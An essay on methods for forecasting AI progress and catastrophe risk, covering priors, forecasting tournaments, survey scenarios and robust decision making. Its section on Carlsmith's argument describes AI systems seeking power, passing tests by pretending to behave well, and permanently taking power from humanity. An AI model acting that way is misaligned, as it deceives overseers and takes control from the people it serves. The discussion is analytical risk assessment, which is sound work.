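Davidson thinks the rule's main fault is its starting point. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, as anybody could have known in 1956. The rule's figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting in months raises the ten-year figure to 99% and counting in two-year steps lowers it to 83%.

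Davidson starts his remedy by asking what a person who had lived in isolation since 1956 could reasonably believe about AGI. Once a year, this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson keeps Laplace's method but makes four assumptions adjustable: when to start counting, what counts as one attempt, how likely the first attempt is to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case given by one particular choice of these assumptions.

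The chance of success on the first attempt matters most. If it is 1/N, and failures count as much as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next n years after T years of failure becomes n/(N + T + n − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's formula again. For the ten years from 2026, the results are:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
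| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-year chance is low, the starting date hardly matters, because a person who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 14 years of failure, or even from 70. But the answer now depends on N, so Davidson needs a basis for choosing it.

Davidson uses four reference classes. The first is technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, and derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 because such a list favours successes. The second is technologies that scientists are trying to build now. This class suggests an upper limit of about 1/100, because a higher figure would imply that several world-changing inventions are about to arrive together. The third is technologies that transformed work and society, which have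 been so rare that the chance should be below 1/130. The fourth is notable mathematical conjectures, which get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. The data are best for conjectures, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and says that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

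The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in the total work done by researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The last two are higher because he expected both to grow quickly, so that a few years would contain many attempts. After combining these versions and allowing for some probability that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

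The framework can also expose a bad choice of reference class. Davidson argues that a year of ancient history should count for less than a year of modern research because it involved far less invention. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate work since then, lowers the estimate for 2036 to 0.22% if the first-year chance is 1/300. When he weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate returns to about 3%.

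A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the approach "useless". Davidson's best answer is a comparison with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The probability of success in those models is much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the probability in his. This comparison answers the objection to the model's structure, but it doesn't show that 1/300 is a better first-trial probability than 1/3,000.

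A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same reasoning should apply to other ambitious goals, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. This is a fair test, and Davidson used a version of it to set his limit of 1/100, though he puts little trust in the exact figure.

The larger limitation is that the imaginary hermit is deliberately told nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider evidence about their capabilities the most important kind. In 2021 he thought that including it would lower the probabilities for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it could easily raise them. A figure like 2.6% is best read as a starting point, before looking at the technology.

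### The case against extinction probabilities

Davidson had decades of attempts to count, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on probability estimates of that risk at all, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. Their argument starts from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, has to explain why to the companies and users who lose out. If its explanation includes a probability, it also has to justify that probability, which it could do with past cases, a theory, or the judgement of somebody with a good forecasting record.

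Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI is far more unusual, and that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but that this figure would apply to today's technology and not to the future systems people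 worry about.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they describe a difference of degree, and that several weak reference classes may still narrow an estimate when no single one is good. Davidson relies on combining weak classes in this way. The reply is stronger for the arrival of AGI, which can be compared with other inventions, than for what a superintelligent system would do afterwards.

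Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact that has never occurred. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and even that guess doesn't address loss of control. A reader of the essay added that astronomers can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect an asteroid, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

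Governments plan for wars and financial crises without a theory comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. The lack of a theory matters less in those cases because there are precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI extinction having neither a precedent nor such a theory.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence that a forecaster is right about alien landings. Records are also almost useless for detecting forecasters who overestimate small risks. They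 imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score it would take about a trillion.

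Much of this difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck cancels out wherever their forecasts agree, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. A test that contains only rare events needs even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. They should expect about three of the events to happen, but almost certainly none will. If the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Such a test can therefore catch people who exaggerate small risks, but their record on other rare events would still have to carry over to AI.

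Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that forecast it. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to round up. They don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on the people who want to restrict AI.

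Commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander wrote that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse, as they claim. They recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee defends stating probabilities, arguing that people who do so can be held to account and that forecasts complement scenarios. But that accountability works only for questions that somebody can settle, which excludes extinction.

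Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, where skill at predicting some is evidence of skill at predicting others. But they warn that a milestone can be worded so that reaching it means little. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question was really about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they didn't think passing such exams would show much about AI's effects on the world.

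### A tournament about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament partly to find out whether accuracy on short-run questions goes together with any particular view of long-run risk. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds for money. The forecasts for years after 2030 posed a problem because nobody could score them in time to pay anyone. Participants therefore gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the other participants would say, and earned rewards for predicting well. (The institute's later panel ran into trouble by asking only for the prediction about others.)

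In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports the median estimates for catastrophe and extinction from AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
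| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

All of these answers came in as percentages, so the enormous effect of asking for odds instead hangs over the smaller ones.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed where they had past cases to count. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, historical plagues imply about a 20% chance of another very deadly natural pandemic by 2100, though not necessarily one large enough to count as a catastrophe. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, both reasonable adjustments for modern medicine. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of global warming. They disagreed seriously about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI.

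Some of the dispute over AI was about which reference class to use. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, recalled that many others saw the latest progress as another round of the hype that had previously led to disappointment. Sceptics also brought up technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than predicted. Their reference class was past predictions about technology, most of which had been too optimistic. McCluskey looked at what AI systems could do, and thought the share of human thinking they could take over had risen from under 1% to around 10% in a decade. He admitted that he never managed to turn this impression into solid evidence.

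Participants on both sides hardly changed their views over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier when no result will prove anyone wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

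The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. These figures may not deserve more trust than the others, because the expert group had only five members and superforecasters' advantage in this part of the tournament came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who talk to one another a lot.

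### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
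| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier contest with a similar result, in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still underestimated it in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

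Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the experts did better on the AI questions. This weakens a side remark by Narayanan and Kapoor. They advised anyone who insists on using the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because generalists trained in forecasting had beaten specialists in earlier research.

Forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that forecasters underestimate technology would have made them worse.

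Participants did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot and may have beaten the no-change method, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many asked about unlikely disasters that didn't happen, and always predicting "no nuclear attack", for example, is accurate until an attack occurs. Many others asked about quantities that change slowly.

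Both methods are base rates, but they can predict very different futures. Suppose the best AI system scored 30% on a test in one year, 45% the next and 60% the year after. A base rate of levels predicts 60% again, while a base rate of trends predicts 75%, because scores have risen by 15 points a year. "No AI has ever won a gold medal" is a base rate of levels. It was accurate in 2022 but a bad guide to the future, because systems were improving quickly. With carbon capture, the mistake was to expect rapid growth. Neither kind of base rate is safer in general, so an author ranking AI futures should probably work out both figures and explain why one applies.

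How far the AI results should shift trust from superforecasters to experts depends on how closely related the four outcomes were. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are roughly 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour (24.6 to 9.7). Multiplying the four probabilities in each column, as if the outcomes were independent, gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which overstates the odds at about 65 to 1. Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it seems to, since it covered some of the same years and also used MATH. Another large batch of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%.

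These results are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-run risk. A survey after the tournament helps explain why. Superforecasters who answered it had given extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%, and they raised the risk of extinction to 1% when asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Experts went from 2% to 6%. So even if the surprises convinced every superforecaster that AGI is coming by 2070, the typical one would still put the risk at a sixth of the typical expert's estimate under the same assumption. The two groups disagree about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the questions resolved so far tested that.

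## Building a probability from conditional steps

There are no past AGI disasters to count, but a forecaster can still split the path to such a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply these chances, as with B, C and D in the list of invented futures. People accept the multiplication but argue about which steps to list and what probability to give each.

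### Six steps to losing control

Carlsmith (2021) used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they base those plans on a reasonably accurate model of what they could do with power over people.

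| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
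| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was especially unsure about step 3. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many faults before deployment. A system that pretended to behave well could pass the tests, though he didn't know how common that would be. At step 4, he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. Step 5 requires the harm to grow from damage worth about six Hurricane Katrinas to humanity losing control of everything.

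Because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, raising any of them by a tenth raises the total by a tenth, but the lower ones can rise further. Raising step 6 to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while raising step 3 to 100% would increase it to about 13%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

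In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The total doubles if each of the first five figures rises by only about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%.

Twelve people publicly reviewed the argument and gave their own figures. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the highest, more than 77%. The median was about 3%. The estimates vary too widely for 5% to be treated as an expert consensus.

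The reviewers' figures for each step are more useful than their totals, because two reviewers can reach the same total while disagreeing widely about the steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both reached a total of about 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, but thought serious harm 95% likely if the first three steps happened. The engineer put those two probabilities at 90% and 10%. If somebody showed that APS systems were possible and affordable, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

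### Donald Trump's six stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises people never to estimate probabilities this way. The wiki entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

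According to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's clearer mistake was about the last two stages. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early states has shown he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next stage should be higher. Silver could have kept his 2% by giving Trump about 40% at each of the first four stages and a combined 75% for the last two.

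Carlsmith discusses three ways in which his own argument might go wrong like this. One is that people find it hard to estimate a step's probability as if they already knew the earlier steps had happened. For example, suppose a disaster requires six mistakes by governments. The governments are equally likely to be careless, with a 90% chance of making each mistake, or careful, with a 50% chance. Someone who considers each mistake by itself will correctly give it a 70% chance, but multiplying these together gives 0.7⁶, or 12%. The true chance of all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27%. After five mistakes, the governments are about 95% likely to be careless, so the sixth mistake has an 88% chance, not 70%.

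People also avoid high probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, but at 85% each they give 38%, and at 95% each they give 74%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 26% from six steps or 11% from ten, even for an event that is certain to happen. An author who wants an outcome to look unlikely can therefore add steps. Readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find the result especially convincing, because they have learned to distrust long stories.

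The third problem is that the outcome can happen without all the steps. Carlsmith mentions that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or that simpler systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that estimating a claim's probability without splitting it into steps can hide how many conditions it depends on. Someone who gives an AI takeover a 10% chance may not have noticed that it requires both a dangerous system and a failure to stop that system.

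As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause the catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%, slightly below his six-step estimate. By the conjunction rule, the shorter version must be at least as probable as the longer one, since it drops the requirement of strong incentives. At least one of his figures must therefore be off, though by less than the noise he admits to. The close match is only weak evidence that using six steps didn't bias him, because he acknowledges that he already had the first answer in mind.

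A person's overall estimate can differ greatly from the product of their probabilities for the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave probabilities for six steps that multiply to 44%, but put the overall chance at 65%. He may have been allowing for other routes to the outcome, or he may have trusted his overall impression more than his answers about the steps. Giving both numbers lets readers ask him about the gap.

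Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to check every conditional probability closely and to estimate the total in a second way, but not to abandon the method. Trump's win is a single case, which people remember because it was unlikely. A similar list of stages would have given a low chance to most of the other Republicans who ran that year, and they lost.

### Many ways to fail

Soares agrees with Yudkowsky about stages and adds that Carlsmith broke the wrong outcome into steps. He thinks AGI is more than 90% likely to ruin humanity within our lifetimes, and that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problems in time, companies have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments have to avoid wrecking the effort. Failure at any of these points can be enough for disaster.

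The arithmetic can be striking. If there are five independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose all five can happen only if governments are careless about AI, which has a 20% chance, and that each then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. In general, the chance of at least one of five routes with a 10% chance each can range from 10%, if they always happen together, to 50%, if no two can happen together.

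Soares accepts that the routes are linked, mainly through how competently humanity behaves, and that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His low estimate of survival therefore rests mostly on one judgement, that humanity will handle AGI badly, and the length of his list adds much less than it seems to.

Listing routes to disaster can make the estimate too high, the opposite of the error that listing steps can cause. Someone reluctant to write a very small number might give 10% to each of 20 independent routes, which implies an 88% chance of disaster. If the right figure for each was 0.1%, the total should have been 2%.

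The choice of which outcome to split into steps can thus determine whether an estimate errs too high or too low. Six steps at 70% each multiply to about 12%, so catastrophe is 12% likely if it requires all six, and 88% likely if survival does. Lifland, who put the risk at 30%, complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, instead of how it might reach a lasting safe state, may lead readers to underestimate the danger. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot.

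Restating a low probability as a high probability of the opposite is a useful way to test one's own reaction, but it isn't an argument about AI, since any low probability sounds overconfident when stated that way. Many-routes arguments do show that, if Carlsmith's figures are right, his total is only a minimum for the risk of catastrophe from AI, as the probability of a single story is. To show that the true figure is much higher, a critic has to name a missing route and estimate how often it leads to catastrophe when the six steps don't. A critic who thinks the six steps themselves are more likely has to say which figure is too low.

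People differ in how much they trust such arguments. In the project that paired 11 worried participants with 11 sceptics, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help to predict anything. After eight weeks of discussion, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups gave about a 90% chance to the first step, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow.

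### Growth if progress is rapid

A survey can ask people to suppose that one step has happened and forecast what comes next. Their answers have to fit together. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average has to equal the estimate they started with:

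0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

Anyone who would find an event reassuring has to be a little more worried if it doesn't happen. This follows from the law of total probability, which applies to any set of scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The scenario descriptions resemble the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's.

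On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The AI experts also thought rapid progress was the least likely of the three. The economists disagreed a lot. A quarter of them gave slow progress about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over five years.

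| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected that even AI that outperforms people at most tasks would bring growth no faster than the United States had after the Second World War. Their main reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, and limits on energy and chips. But they were far less sure about growth in the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, the median economist's range (the middle 80% of the possibilities) ran from 1% to 7% a year.

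What the 14% can support depends on what respondents were estimating, which Karger and colleagues describe in more than one way. Their introduction mentions the probability that the world ends up in each scenario, but their results section says that respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match. The panel's organisers had trouble with this distinction between outcome and verdict in 2025. If respondents were forecasting the verdict, and thought the panel would pick "rapid" 10% of the time when progress wasn't rapid and reject it 10% of the time when it was, an answer of 14% would imply that they gave rapid progress only a 5% chance.

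Karger and colleagues also split the variance of the long-run economic forecasts into parts to see why people disagree. They found that people disagree mainly because they expect different effects from the same progress in AI, rather than different progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite.

A rough calculation with the published figures shows how this can happen. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. Keeping the chance at 14% but replacing the economists' 3.5% growth under rapid progress with the AI experts' 5.3% raises the forecast by 0.25 points.

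The finding depends on respondents having imagined much the same world when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues think their written explanations support this. But if two economists imagined different versions of the rapid scenario, their disagreement about the AI would look like a disagreement about the scenario's effects.

Some economists also gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth could then reach 10% can't also be almost sure that growth will be between 2% and 3%. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' sets of answers had this kind of conflict, with an overall forecast too narrow to be a mixture of the separate scenarios. Anyone working through six dependent steps should expect some inconsistencies too, since trained economists had them with only three scenarios.

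### Putting a risk back together

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered similar questions about disasters in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which defines a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament did (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years), the median expert gave these chances of one caused by AI:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
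|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Those who expected faster progress to be more dangerous mostly argued that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because smaller ones would first prompt protective measures.

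The panel thought those smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts gave it an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% overall.

When asked where such an event would come from, forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This ranking covers harms that start at 50 deaths. It may be quite wrong for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, since a faulty update can easily kill 50 people but would be unlikely to kill 800 million.

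A planner who wants one figure for the risk of catastrophe by 2100 needs probabilities for the scenarios as well as the risks within them. As an illustration, the economists' weights can supply the missing part. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no risk for moderate progress, so call it m:

0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × m + 0.140 × 10% ≈ 2.2% + 0.474m.

If moderate progress is only as dangerous as slow progress, m is 2% and the total is about 3%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, m is 10% and the total is about 7%. The unknown value of m therefore matters more than the 10% risk under rapid progress, which adds 1.4 percentage points to the total, while moderate progress could add anything from 0.9 to 4.7. Using the superforecasters' weights instead hardly changes the range, which becomes 3.0% to 6.4%.

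Strictly speaking, nobody should combine the figures this way, because the law of total probability applies to one person's beliefs, and these figures come from different people in surveys several months apart. The weights are also means, while the risks are medians. People who expect rapid progress may also rate its risk highest, and multiplying separate averages leaves out that correlation. For example, if one person gives rapid progress a 5% chance and a 1% risk, and another gives it a 35% chance and a 30% risk, the averages are 20% and 15.5%, which multiply to 3.1%. Multiplying each person's own figures first gives 0.05% and 10.5%, which average 5.3%. The institute could avoid the problem by asking each panelist for all the parts, calculating each person's total, and taking the median of the totals.

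Only one scenario can be the best match in 2030, so only the forecasts that assumed that scenario can be scored. If progress is moderate, as the economists think most likely, nobody will be able to check whether 2% and 10% were good estimates for the other two scenarios.

### A condition is not a cause

A conditional probability describes what someone would expect after learning that progress had been rapid, and they would also infer other things about the world from that news. The difference between 2% and 10% therefore may not be due entirely to rapid progress, and slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four fifths. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its scenarios only partially identify the extra risk.

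For instance, rapid progress may be more common in worlds where governments are racing each other to build AI. Suppose a race carries a 12% risk of catastrophe, there is no risk without a race, and the speed of AI progress affects neither figure. If five in six rapid-progress worlds have a race but only one in six slow-progress worlds does, the risk is 10% given rapid progress and 2% given slow progress. These are the panel's two figures, yet in this example a law that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

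The error can also go the other way. If governments slowed AI down because it had started to do alarming things, slow progress would partly be a sign of danger, and the gap between the two figures would understate the effect of speed. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their estimate that AI could remove about 10 million people from the American workforce by 2050, which they got by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one.

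To estimate a policy's effect, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how likely a catastrophe would be if governments imposed a particular limit on AI next year, and how likely it would be if they didn't. Respondents would have to assume that everything up to that decision was the same in both cases.

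## Scenarios published without probabilities

In 2026, the UK government and the OECD both published scenarios for AI in 2030 but declined to say how likely each one was. Economists did give probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress when researchers asked them.

Scenario writers who leave out probabilities do so mainly because of deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. People also shape these outcomes, partly by reacting to scenarios, so a government that reads about a disaster may prevent it. Publishing a number can also do harm, because an official who reads that a future has a 6% chance may stop planning for it, even though nobody could show that 6% is a better estimate than 2% or 20%.

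The Government Office for Science goes further and claims that uncertainty of this kind "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That seems too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends reducing the uncertainty by tracking real-world tests of AI, the rate of new algorithms and the appearance of new abilities. Two more years of measurements may not produce a sound probability for 2030, but they could make some futures much less plausible.

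### Choosing a plan without predicting the future

Planners who don't know which future is coming can still ask how each plan would fare in many possible futures. Researchers at RAND turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

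An analyst lists the options, the goals and the unknowns. A computer model then runs every option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those unknowns. The analyst looks for the futures in which a plan fails and works out what they have in common. The planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analyst tests it again. This process produces scenarios that describe what would make a particular plan fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this approach with using models to describe a single best-estimate future.

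Here is an invented example on a much smaller scale. A government wants to help people who lose office jobs to AI before 2030. It can wait, launch a large retraining programme now, or start a small one and expand it if unemployment among office workers passes a set level. The table gives the total cost to the country in billions of pounds.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
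|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 8 | 20 | 11 |
| Large programme now | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Start small, expand if needed | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

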